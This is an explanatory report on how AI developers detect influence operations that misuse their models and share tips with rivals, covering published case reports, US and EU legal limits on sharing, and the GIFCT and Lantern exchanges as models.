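### Whom OpenAI told about "Dark Clark"

OpenAI wrote that it had shared information on both October cases with "the relevant authorities", according to Bot Mutiny. This doesn't rule out sharing with other companies, because OpenAI's August report had not mentioned Meta either.

Anthropic would have been an obvious company for OpenAI to tell about "Dark Clark". The operators asked ChatGPT about Politology, the former Wagner influence arm that Anthropic had linked to the radio station in Bangui, far more often than about any other Russian organisation. They also claimed credit for stunts that others had attributed to Politology, including a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. OpenAI could not determine whether Politology was behind "Dark Clark".

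Lautman reported that in July INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner found invoices showing that Politology paid for both ChatGPT and Claude. Nobody has established that "Dark Clark" used those accounts, but its operators' reports on pay and dismissals resemble the personnel work that the operator in Bangui gave Claude. Many businesses use AI for such work, so the resemblance is only a reason to look further. OpenAI and Anthropic could compare payment details and login records, which would provide much stronger evidence.

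### What a rival could search for

The table lists traces from the five cases that another developer could look for in its own users' requests.

| Operation | Possible search terms and patterns |
|---|---|
| Data Center Bandwagon | Requests in Chinese for short English comments on capacity auctions; the hashtags #capacityauction and #datacentersuccess; work reports on avoiding detection by Facebook |
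| Tech and Tariffs | Tariff cartoons that must show Trump and leave out Xi; the term "water army"; the posts about a ChatGPT data leak |
| International Burke Institute | The names of the institute and its index; the Telegram channels "Lahme Ente" and "American Observer"; text from the institute's reports on individual countries |
| Dark Clark | "Mia Clark" and the Social Research Center; emails to schools in Lima about Bandera; a script about the water supply in La Paz |
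| Bogus Bylines | Requests in Persian to improve articles and write pitches under the same few bylines; batches of comments in English and Persian |

The invented names are the most useful, since hardly any innocent user would ask a model to write as Mia Clark. The seven journalists' names would work the same way. Without these names, a search for Persian speakers who want help with English articles would return mostly genuine journalists, academics and students.

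Competitors may also find good leads in text that OpenAI's models did not write. The posts about a data leak did not appear to come from ChatGPT, and neither did the Burke Institute's country reports. People may have written them unaided, but the operators could also have used Claude, Gemini or another model. The developers of those models could search their records for the published wording.

The June and August reports contain no email addresses, IP addresses or payment details. These would identify an operator more reliably than a topic or a phrase, but publishing them could expose an innocent person and would show operators what to change. The reports also include many of the operators' language mistakes, which operators can learn from too. The Burke Institute's staff now know that "Svetofor coalition" gave them away, and a proofreader could catch the next such phrase. The users in the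 data-centre case had studied Facebook's systems closely, so similar operators probably read OpenAI's reports.

### How companies' reports differ

Companies also publish their findings in different forms, which affects how quickly an investigator elsewhere can use them.

| Company | What its 2026 reports contain | What a rival would still need |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A detailed account of each case with examples of posts, and often a Breakout rating | A list of indicators ready to search, which the June and August reports lack |
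| Anthropic | Several cases in one report, with tables of indicators for some and a fuller list on request for GTG-54002 | Indicators for the other cases, such as the fake accounts in Kenya |
| Meta | Numbers of accounts and followers, advertising costs, the source of some leads, and indicators on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data | The prompts, and the names of the AI models that operators used |

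Anthropic's tables and Meta's GitHub files are the quickest to use, because an investigator can copy a domain straight into a search. OpenAI's written accounts take longer to read but explain more about how the operators worked. This detail is useful to other AI developers, which see requests to their models rather than domains.

Meta removed an Israeli network with 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts. The network sent automated requests to an AI company's model to produce comments in bulk. Meta's report includes a list of indicators but leaves out the fact most useful to a developer, the name of the AI company. A developer that suspects it was the supplier could look for requests about politics in Togo, Gabon and France from a single customer. It could also search for "Mother-Child", the operators' name for using fake accounts to boost their main ones. Meta may have warned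 the AI company privately.

Google and Microsoft have used other formats. Microsoft's Storm-2035 report named websites and quoted their articles. In January 2025, Google described how state-backed groups used Gemini, but it organised its findings by country rather than by operation. This format is more useful for understanding general trends than for finding a particular customer.

Some large developers, including xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba, do not appear to publish comparable reports on how influence operators use their models. Mistral's apparent lack of reports is notable because its models complied most often in the tests by Quelle and colleagues. These companies can still use what OpenAI and Anthropic publish, but outsiders cannot tell whether they do.

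### Delay, selection and names

A report is often too late to stop the activity it describes. Anthropic published a report in September 2026 on bans that went back to December 2025, so a rival that relied on it could have learned of an operator nine months after the ban. Meta published quarterly reports until May 2025 and has since published them less often. OpenAI's shorter reports can come out faster, but OpenAI had examined the Burke Institute's website by 17 July, more than five weeks before it published its report. The accounts that alleged a ChatGPT leak had been active since late 2025, and OpenAI described them in June.

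Investigators may need some of the time before publication to trace a network, but a company can avoid most of the harm from the delay by warning other companies privately first, as OpenAI apparently did with Meta.

Selection is harder to correct because each company decides which cases to publish and rarely discloses how many it leaves out. OpenAI seems to have chosen its October cases partly for their unusual methods, since it described "Dark Clark" as the most complex attempt to run a front identity that it had disrupted. Brandt wants AI developers to report regularly, as social media companies learned to do, so that journalists and researchers have a continuous record. A company could still omit embarrassing cases from regular reports. If each report also gave the total number of operations banned, including unpublished ones, readers could at least see what share the company had published.

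Readers also have to work out when two companies are describing the same operator, because companies use different names. OpenAI invents names such as "Dark Clark", Anthropic assigns GTG numbers, and Meta listed the Burke Institute network as "5. Russia". The contents page of OpenAI's June 2025 report mixes the company's own names, such as "Sneer Review", with Microsoft's "STORM-2035". The Chinese network Spamouflage is also called DRAGONBRIDGE, and Politology is also called La Compania.

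When companies use different names for the same operator, an investigator may miss a match or count one operation twice. A common name would make matches like the one OpenAI found in the "A2Z" case easier to spot, though it could make an uncertain connection look settled. In June 2026, OpenAI found that an account in "Tech and Tariffs" had shared images used by an earlier Chinese operation against the president of the Philippines, but decided this was not enough to treat the two as the same operation. A public list of each company's names for an operator, with its confidence in every match, would let investigators compare cases without hiding such doubts.

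## What the law lets one developer tell another

OpenAI left out of its public reports the email addresses, IP addresses and payment details that would best help a competitor identify an operator, but it could send these privately. US law generally allows one company to give another a customer's account details, but the rules for sharing prompts are less clear. A federal statute protects companies that share information about cyberattacks, though it probably doesn't cover an operation that only spreads propaganda. Antitrust, data protection and defamation law add risks, each affecting different parts of the message.

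### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015 so that companies could warn each other and the government about attacks with less fear of lawsuits. It is often called CISA 2015, although it is separate from the agency CISA. The Act protects the exchange of "cyber threat indicators". The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) defines an indicator as "information that is necessary to describe or identify" any of the following:

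- malicious reconnaissance, such as unusual traffic that seems meant to gather technical details about a weakness
- a method of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability
- a security vulnerability
- a method of tricking a legitimate user into helping an attacker past a security control
- malicious remote control of a computer system
- the actual or potential harm from an incident
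- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, if no other law forbids disclosing it

The law strongly protects the sharing of information that qualifies as an indicator. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* lets a company share an indicator with any other company "notwithstanding any other provision of law", which overrides most privacy statutes. The same section exempts the exchange from antitrust law. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to promptly dismiss a lawsuit against a company for sending or receiving an indicator in line with the Act.

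The sender must be trying to protect a computer system or the information on it. Before sharing, it must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. The recipient must respect any lawful restrictions the sender sets, such as a ban on forwarding. The Act does not require anyone to share an indicator or to act on one.

The U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* also excludes price-fixing, boycotts and exchanges of customer lists from the antitrust exemption. A monthly file of thousands of suspicious customers might begin to resemble a customer list, though a tip about one hacker isn't one in the usual sense.

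### Whether an influence operation qualifies

Most of the influence operations that OpenAI and Anthropic have described probably fall outside the Act. It defines a cybersecurity threat as an action that may lead to "an unauthorized effort to adversely impact the security, availability, confidentiality, or integrity" of a computer system or its data. The ChatGPT users who wrote about electricity bills were not attacking OpenAI's computers or X's. Claude was working normally when it wrote articles for the French advertising agency's fake newsrooms.

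The definition also excludes anything that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service". Developers usually ban influence operators for breaking their terms, so this exclusion closely fits operators who use ordinary ChatGPT accounts. A lawyer could argue that it doesn't apply to business customers such as the French agency, but the agency's conduct would still have to threaten a computer system to meet the definition.

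Another exclusion covers actions that the First Amendment protects. It may matter less for operators abroad, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating outside the United States have no First Amendment rights. An American who runs fake accounts is more likely to fall under it, since the First Amendment protects a good deal of anonymous and even false political speech.

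Two arguments support a broader reading of the Act, but each faces an objection. Fake accounts arguably damage the "integrity" of the information on X, and a separate federal statute on government computer security defines integrity to include authenticity. But on that reading almost any lie on a website would be a cybersecurity threat, which Congress is unlikely to have intended. A banned operator who returns with a foreign phone number also gets around an access control, but the Act deals with controls that protect a system and its data, and a ban on propagandists mainly protects readers.

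Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) quotes Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an organisation through which companies share cyber intelligence. He said he could make a good argument that the Act's definitions cover "a lot of what we need for AI", but he also wanted Congress to add definitions for distillation attacks. If the Act needs clearer wording for attacks that take something from a developer, it covers a tip about political comments even less clearly.

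The Act partly covers some operations because their operators also hack. Part of the Iranian network that Facebook removed in 2018 had tried to break into accounts and spread malware. A company could share traces of the malware under the Act, but the protection would not automatically extend to the names of the network's fake news sites.

### A law that keeps expiring

The Act was written to last ten years. Since September 2025, Congress has renewed it only for short periods, usually in government funding bills.

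| Dates | Status |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force |
| 1 October to 11 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force |
| 31 January to 2 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under another short extension |

Congress first renewed the Act through January 2026 (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*). The second renewal ran through September and applied retroactively from the original expiry date (Wiley Connect, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). The third moved the deadline to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). In early December 2026 the Act was therefore still in force but days from expiring.

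Companies may still share information during a lapse, but the Act does not protect new exchanges, as Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* explains. It still protects anything they shared before the lapse. The retroactive renewal later covered the gap, but a company that sent a warning in October 2025 could not have known that it would. DWT's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) observes that this pattern of lapse and renewal makes it hard for companies to make long-term plans for sharing.

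A dispute about online speech is the main obstacle to a longer renewal. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, wants an amendment to stop officials from pressuring social media companies, the conduct at issue in *Murthy v. Missouri*. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has proposed extending the Act to 2035. In October, Roll Call reported that Congress might leave the matter to the next Congress, which takes office in January, after the current extension ends.

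### When sharing becomes an antitrust problem

Without the Act's exemption, ordinary competition law applies. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A plaintiff must first show that competitors made an agreement, not just that they acted alike. Courts condemn some agreements automatically, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers.

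Courts judge most exchanges of information under the "rule of reason". They ask whether the exchange harms competition, whether its benefits make up for the harm, and whether the companies could have achieved those benefits in a less restrictive way. Plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

A tip from one developer to another does not normally restrain competition. When OpenAI warned Anthropic about the operator in Kenya, Anthropic investigated and banned an account under its own policies. The antitrust risk would be greater if developers agreed to ban anyone that one of them had banned. A marketing agency that one developer had wrongly identified as an influence operator could then lose access to every major model, and might sue over a group boycott. Developers can reduce this risk by deciding separately and recording their reasons.

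In April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in a joint statement that they would apply the rule of reason to the sharing of cyber threat information. They said properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns because threat data is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. The same is true of an operator's batch size or a list of fake accounts, but less so of how much an advertising agency pays for Claude each month, so a tip should leave that out.

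However, the 2014 statement covers only cybersecurity and does not bind courts or private plaintiffs. In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They were still working on an update in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

### Joint action on online speech

Since 2025 the FTC has treated some joint decisions about political content as possible antitrust violations. In February 2025, under chair Andrew Ferguson, it opened an inquiry into what it called "tech censorship" and asked whether platforms had coordinated. That June it let the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic merge only if they agreed not to coordinate with others to withhold advertising from publishers because of their politics.

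The FTC also demanded records from Media Matters, an advocacy group that had criticised X, as part of an investigation into advertising boycotts. A federal judge blocked the demand in August 2025, finding that it was probably retaliation for protected speech. Courts can therefore limit the agency, but an investigation is expensive even for a company that eventually wins.

A case that the Justice Department joined in July 2025 is more relevant to tips. The plaintiffs had sued members of the Trusted News Initiative, through which news organisations and platforms warned each other about claims they considered false. The department told the court that antitrust law also protects competition between viewpoints.

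None of these cases concerned a tip about a covert foreign operation. That difference matters because a tip can describe fake identities and coordinated accounts without judging an opinion. But the operator may dispute the facts. The International Burke Institute still insists it is a legitimate think tank, and it could present itself as a publisher that competing companies had conspired to silence. Developers would be in a stronger position if their messages focused on the borrowed names and copied articles and left out the institute's view of Russia.

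### The lawsuit over an AI slowdown

Antitrust law became a more prominent concern for AI developers in September 2026, over a different kind of cooperation. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow AI development together for the sake of safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed that day.

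Six days later, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies. They claim the companies made an illegal agreement that would make subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) adds that the plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own but object to "collective restraint".

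Amodei had foreseen the problem, and his essay asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed "to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin. Neither man was referring to tips about customers, which their companies were already exchanging.

The lawsuit is a poor guide to how a court would treat such a tip, because a slowdown could leave every subscriber with a weaker product, while a tip affects a customer who may be breaking the rules. Even so, company lawyers might become warier of any contact with competitors if a court decided that public replies to an essay could amount to an agreement.

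The political response has been mixed. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity in asking for both regulation and an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration used that term to describe the companies' request for an exemption as an attempt to protect their position from competition.

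In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, published antitrust experts' answers to a question about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of AI. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. It does not name the experts or count their answers, so readers can't tell how large the majority was.

The experts' reasons differed. One thought existing law was enough and preferred direct regulation of AI. Another warned that industries had often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. A third doubted that courts may weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected engineers' defence that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public. At least one expert was open to an exemption, fearing a "slippery slope" without clear rules.

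Several recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a proposed plan. These letters would suit tips about influence operations better than they would suit a slowdown, because the companies could describe exactly what they intend to exchange. The department issued one in October 2014 for a service through which companies would share data about cyberattacks.

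### Prompts and account records

A tip that raises no antitrust concern may still violate a customer's privacy. The main U.S. statute on this is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which distinguishes the contents of communications from records about the customer.

| What a covered service wants to disclose | To another company | To a government body |
|---|---|---|
| Contents, such as the text of a message | Only under an exception | Only under an exception |
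| Account records, such as an IP address | Allowed | Only under an exception |

The law is stricter about telling the government than about telling a competitor. OpenAI could give Google an operator's IP address without a court order, but to give it to the FBI, it would need an order, the operator's consent or another exception. One exception covers danger of death or serious injury, but few influence operations would qualify.

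"Contents" includes any information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, so a summary of what an operator asked ChatGPT to write might count even if it quotes nothing directly.

Whether the statute covers chatbots is uncertain. Congress had in mind email and companies that stored or processed data for customers. A chatbot resembles those companies' services, since it processes text that users send and the developer often stores the conversation. But the statute protects such data only if the provider may not access it for purposes other than storage or processing, and many developers' terms let them train on consumer conversations. Business contracts often forbid this, so an advertising agency's prompts might have better protection than a private user's.

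Lawyers can also disagree about who receives a prompt. If the user is writing to the developer, the developer is the recipient and may disclose the prompt, much as someone who receives a letter may show it to others. If the developer only carries and processes text on the user's behalf, the restrictions are more likely to apply.

Even a covered service may disclose contents with the user's consent, or when necessary to protect the provider's own rights or property. Consent may come from the terms of use. OpenAI's 2024 privacy policy, for example, listed "industry peers" among those who could receive data about users who broke its rules. A court might still ask whether users had agreed to share their conversations. The property exception is hard to apply to a tip that mainly benefits a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish extracts from operators' prompts, so their lawyers presumably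 think at least one of these arguments works.

### European data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including an email address and often an IP address. It doesn't make the American distinction between contents and records. It applies to companies established in the EU and to companies elsewhere that offer services to people in the EU. It would protect the French agency's employees but not the agency itself, because it doesn't cover data about companies. An operator in Kenya would normally fall under Kenya's data protection law instead.

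Under the GDPR, a developer needs a legal basis for sharing personal data. For a tip, this would probably be "legitimate interests", which means the developer must have a good reason, must need to share the data for that reason, and must weigh that reason against the person's rights. The GDPR's introductory text mentions preventing fraud and protecting networks as possible legitimate interests, but not stopping influence operations. Sending one address to a developer the operator probably uses would be easier to justify than sending it to every developer in the industry.

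The GDPR gives extra protection to information that reveals political opinions, and none of its exceptions neatly fits a private tip. An operator paid to praise a minister may not agree with the praise, so the prompts may reveal nothing about the operator's own views. But prompts can reveal other people's opinions, as the dossiers in the People's Mojahedin case may have done. The EU's highest court has interpreted the protected categories broadly, to include information that reveals them indirectly.

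The recipient must also normally tell people within a month that it has obtained their data, unless telling them would seriously undermine the purpose of obtaining it, as warning an operator probably would. The maximum fine for serious breaches is 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

A developer can reveal less by sending a "hash" of an email address, a string of characters calculated from it, instead of the address itself. The recipient calculates hashes of its own customers' addresses and looks for a match. In September 2025 the EU court held that coded data might not count as personal data for a recipient who can't identify the person. But a recipient with the same customer can identify them, and the hash is sent to find such matches. Hashing therefore protects the operator's identity from companies that have never dealt with them, but the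 GDPR problem remains for companies that have.

### Naming the wrong person

A false accusation can be defamatory even if the sender tells only one competitor. In the United States, a private person suing for defamation must generally show that the statement was false and damaged their reputation, and that the sender was at least negligent. A public official must show that the sender knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. Many states also protect good-faith statements between people with a common interest. This protection could cover two investigators looking for the same operator, but the sender can lose it by spreading the claim too widely.

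English defamation law is harder on a developer that shares an accusation, because if it is sued, it usually has to prove that the accusation was true. It might then have to choose between losing the case and revealing how it detects operators.

Stating an attribution with "moderate confidence" makes it more accurate but doesn't always prevent a lawsuit, since readers may assume that the company has secret evidence. Statements about a competitor need particular care. In 2023, a US appeals court allowed the software company Enigma to pursue a false-advertising claim against its competitor Malwarebytes, which had labelled Enigma's programs "malicious" and "threats". The court treated these labels as factual statements that could be proved wrong.

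Attributions can easily go too far, as the Kenyan news story did when it blamed the energy minister personally. A tip that named the minister would have added an accusation that Anthropic had no evidence for, and the name would not have helped OpenAI or Anthropic find the operator's account.

### An invented tip

Suppose an American developer discovers that somebody at a marketing agency in Lisbon is using a consumer account to write comments opposing a new railway. The comments appear on X under the names of invented local residents. An investigator at the developer drafts a message to a competitor with six pieces of information. The developer's lawyer assumes that the 2015 Act doesn't apply because nobody has attacked a computer.

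| Information in the draft | Rules that apply | What a cautious lawyer would change |
|---|---|---|
| **Email address** used to open the account | The Stored Communications Act allows a company to share this record with another company. The GDPR requires a legal basis. | Replace the address with a hash. Remove the phone number, payment details and monthly spending. |
| **IP address** and three months of logins | The same rules as for the email address. | Keep only addresses and times connected with the comments. Warn the recipient if other people share the address. |
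| **Prompt text** asking for 40 angry comments, with a client's letter attached | The Stored Communications Act may restrict contents. The GDPR applies, perhaps with its stricter rules on political opinions. | Remove the prompt and letter. Quote a comment already published on X instead. |
| **Behavioural signature**: 40 comments at a time, each under 200 characters, every weekday at 7 a.m. | The timing is probably an account record, but the request for 40 short comments may count as contents. The GDPR applies if the pattern is linked to a person. | Keep the numbers and timing. Remove the subject of the comments and any file name that identifies the client. |
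| **Public account names** of 12 X accounts | The Stored Communications Act doesn't restrict names found on the open web, but it may if the user pasted them into a prompt. The GDPR can still apply to public information. | Record where investigators found each name. Remove accounts that may belong to real residents. |
| **Named suspect**, described as running the campaign for a construction company | Defamation law and the GDPR. | Remove the person and the client. Say that the account appears to belong to a marketing agency, and give the level of confidence. |

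The lawyer would also remove any request that the competitor ban the customer, and add a statement that each company should make its own decision. Deciding separately lowers the antitrust risk, and it is good investigative practice because the first developer may be wrong. A restriction on forwarding would keep the details from companies that have no use for them.

The edited tip still contains a hash, several IP addresses, a distinctive pattern and up to 12 account names. A competitor could find the same operator with any of these. The most serious loss is the prompt text, but the public comments can replace it here because the operator posted them unchanged. That would not work for the "Stop News" video prompts, whose exact wording never appeared in the published videos.

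The advice would change if the same email address had also sent phishing messages to the railway's staff. The address would then probably be a cyber threat indicator, and until 11 December 2026 the 2015 Act would protect the developer under US law if it shared the address. The Act does not override the GDPR, and it would still not cover sharing the comments about the railway.

### An obstacle or an excuse

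Industry groups argue that legal risk discourages useful sharing. In November 2026, 35 of them asked Congress for longer protection for companies that share cyberattack data with federal agencies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). The Frontier Model Forum argues that legal ambiguity can undermine sharing, and warns that companies will hold back if joining a voluntary exchange triggers a duty to report to a regulator.

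Others think the companies exaggerate the problem. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller is less hostile but also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Both pieces respond to the debate over coordinated safety work and a slowdown, so they don't settle what a developer may reveal about a customer.

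The lapses of the 2015 Act provide more direct evidence. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal, though uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. Members of his alliance had already committed to sharing, so they were among the companies least likely to stop. His evidence also concerns sharing about cyberattacks, which the Act protects when it is in force. OpenAI told Anthropic about the operator in Kenya even though the Act probably didn't cover the subject.

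US law gives a developer little reason to withhold a tip that contains only account records and a pattern of use. The legal obstacles are greater when a tip includes prompts, data about people in Europe or the name of a suspect. This may help explain why the tips that companies have acknowledged seem to be brief, although the companies have not published them.

A company lawyer can also have good-faith reasons to advise against sharing. The developer has no general duty to warn a competitor, so it risks little by staying silent, while sharing could lead to a lawsuit that costs money even if the developer would probably win. Clearer rules could change that advice. Congress could add covert influence operations to the 2015 Act, but it would first have to define them in a way that excludes ordinary political speech, and a disagreement about speech is already holding up the Act's renewal. A business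 review letter would be quicker, but it would cover only antitrust law, not the questions about prompts and personal data.

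## Standing exchanges for terrorist content and child abuse

Competing technology companies already share information about two other kinds of abuse under formal legal agreements. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) runs a database that helps companies recognise known terrorist files. The Tech Coalition, an industry association, runs Lantern, through which companies alert each other to child sexual abuse. An exchange for influence operations could borrow many of their rules, especially Lantern's. Their technology for matching files would help much less, because covert propaganda is mostly lawful text that an AI model can reword as often as an operator likes.

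### How the terrorism database works

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. By the end of 2025 it had 39 members, according to its *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). Seven joined that year, including TikTok, Roblox and Anthropic. X left to focus on internal safety work, according to GIFCT.

The database contains hashes, not the files themselves. As with an email address, software calculates a file's hash, a short digital fingerprint that nobody can turn back into the original picture or video. Two companies can therefore find out that they have the same video without sending it to each other:

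1. The first company finds a terrorist video on its service and calculates the hash. If the video meets GIFCT's inclusion rules, the company adds the hash to the database with a label, but no user data.
2. Somebody uploads a file to a second company's service. That company calculates the file's hash and looks for a match in the database.
3. If there is a match, a reviewer at the second company looks at the file and decides whether it breaks that company's own rules.

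The simplest kind of hash changes completely if somebody alters a single pixel. Companies can also use "perceptual" hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes or compresses an image.

At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes of about 408,000 distinct items. These included 329,000 images and 79,000 videos, but only about 200 texts, all related to PDF files. Members can also add footage soon after an attack if GIFCT's board approves. This happened twice in 2025, after stabbings in Finland and Russia that the attackers livestreamed.

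### Inclusion rules and criticism

At first, the database covered only images and videos from groups on the United Nations sanctions list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State. GIFCT later added footage that attackers had filmed, then manifestos and branded propaganda. Most hashes now have a label for the type of behaviour. About 76 per cent of these labels are for glorifying terrorist acts, 16 per cent for graphic violence, 6 per cent for recruitment and instruction, and 2 per cent for imminent threats.

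The database's largest category, "glorification", is also one of the most disputed. In a 2021 presentation, the legal scholar evelyn douek criticised the unclear definition of the category, which then accounted for 72 per cent of the database. She also objected that outsiders did not know what was in the database and that people had no remedy for mistakes. A civil society letter published by APC, a network of digital rights groups, warned that nobody outside could check whether companies were removing lawful speech or destroying evidence of war crimes. The same footage has the same hash whether an account posts it as propaganda or as evidence. EFF, a digital rights group, argued that governments on GIFCT's advisory committee could push for definitions of terrorism that suited them.

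GIFCT has answered some of this criticism. It publishes the breakdown of labels, and it promised in its *Hash-Sharing Database Review* to carry out recommendations from START, a terrorism research centre, during 2025. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* credits both GIFCT and the Tech Coalition with building in human rights safeguards, but calls for continuous checks.

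Members had given feedback on only about 2 per cent of the hashes by the end of 2025. Nearly all of it agreed with the original label, but no second company had recorded an opinion on the other 98 per cent. GIFCT names 23 members that use the database or are connecting to it, so one company's mistake can affect many services if reviewers there are careless.

### Lantern

Lantern's members share information about people as well as files. Each piece, which they call a "signal", can be a web address, account details, a hash, a keyword or a prompt entered into an AI model. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, the programme had 31 participants at the end of that year: 28 technology companies and three financial institutions.

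Before sharing a signal through Lantern, a company must review the case manually and confirm that it involves child sexual exploitation or abuse. The company attaches at least one tag from a common list and uploads the signal to ThreatExchange, a system that Meta developed. Other participants can search for the same person or material on their own services, but they must investigate for themselves and may act only if they find a violation of their own policies.

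In one case, Meta shared signals about adults who appeared to be arranging the abuse of children for money. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used those signals to find and close 18 accounts connected to suspected sales or purchases. Block would have found it hard to recognise the payments as part of the abuse without Meta's information. An AI developer has much the same problem when an influence operation requests a translation that looks harmless.

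The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* allows a comparison between two years:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that recipients acted against | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Web addresses that recipients blocked or removed | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Pieces of content that recipients acted against | 7,048 | 17,778 |
| Companies that shared signals | 8 | 15 |
| Companies that reported what they did with signals | 9 | 21 |

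These figures exclude anything the sender had already done, so they measure whether recipients acted, which is the second test of sharing. They don't show whether offenders came back under new accounts. No AI developer publishes a comparable figure for tips about influence operations.

Participants shared 983,602 signals in 2025, considerably more than the year before, but actions against accounts fell by more than two thirds. The Tech Coalition attributes changes between years partly to how companies track and report results, and describes its totals as minimums. It also says that some signals are too old to be useful and that companies are sharing fewer account details. Only 6,941 signals in 2025, or 0.7 per cent, were account information, and almost all the rest were web addresses and hashes. An exchange for influence operations that reported only how many indicators it handled could easily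 look more successful than it was.

To protect privacy, Lantern requires applicants to show that they have trained investigators and a privacy policy that tells users how the company shares their data. Companies sign a legal agreement, take annual training and delete signals on a set schedule. Sharing each signal must be lawful, necessary and proportionate to the suspected violation. If the suspect is a child, the sender takes extra care to verify the case, and the Tech Coalition helps it send the signal only to the company directly concerned.

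The Tech Coalition commissioned a human rights assessment from the consultancy BSR before launching the programme, and commissioned further reviews in 2025. The Tech Coalition checks compliance itself, and reported that 30 of the 31 participants passed the 2025 compliance review. The other joined too late to take part. Outsiders can read the rules but, for good reason in this case, can't inspect the signals.

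### Why influence operations fit less well

Images of child sexual abuse are illegal in most countries, and GIFCT tries to limit its database to severe material that members broadly agree on. Most covert propaganda, however, would be lawful if someone posted the same words openly. The comments about data centres and electricity bills broke OpenAI's rules because of who wrote them and how those people hid their involvement. A database of those comments would also match posts by Americans who had copied one because they agreed with it.

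Hashing works poorly even for text that clearly belongs to an operation. The Kenyan operator had Claude write 50 different posts at a time, so a hash of one post would not have matched the other 49. Software can search for similar meanings instead of identical words, but it would also find posts by Kenyans who sincerely praised the energy minister for stopping a price rise.

Pictures and videos are easier to match. Companies could share hashes of the logos of fake veterans' groups or the portraits of the International Burke Institute's invented analysts. This would catch an operator who reused a file, but a more careful one could generate a new face for each account in a few minutes.

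Investigators therefore have to judge whether the accounts behind the posts are secretly working together. A database that returns only "match" or "no match" cannot record how confident they are in that judgment.

Mistakes would also be harder to defend politically. A shared list of suspected propagandists could include real campaigners, and several large companies might then treat them with suspicion simultaneously. douek called this kind of joint moderation "content cartels" and saw it spreading from terrorist content to influence operations. Her complaint about the lack of a remedy would apply more strongly to a list of people whom companies suspect because of their political activity.

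### What could carry over

Lantern is a better model for sharing intelligence on influence operations than the terrorism database, because it requires human judgement from both the sender and the recipient. It also accepts the kind of evidence that AI developers hold. Participants shared 32,729 keywords and AI prompts in 2025, so the "Stop News" operators' video prompts would have fitted the format, although Lantern covers child abuse, not influence operations.

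| Part of the existing exchanges | How it could work for influence operations |
|---|---|
| **Common format:** senders choose tags from an agreed list | Tags for fake identities, repeated batches or a return after a ban, plus the sender's confidence in any attribution |
| **Rules on use:** recipients investigate and decide for themselves | The same rule, and a ban on using the information to win customers |
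| **Limited circulation:** signals about child suspects go only to the company concerned | Personal details go only to developers that the operator probably uses |
| **Feedback:** recipients can comment on a signal and report what they did | Three standard replies: no match, already banned, or newly banned |
| **Published statistics:** the organiser counts signals and resulting actions | Yearly totals of tips sent, investigated and acted on, without customers' names |

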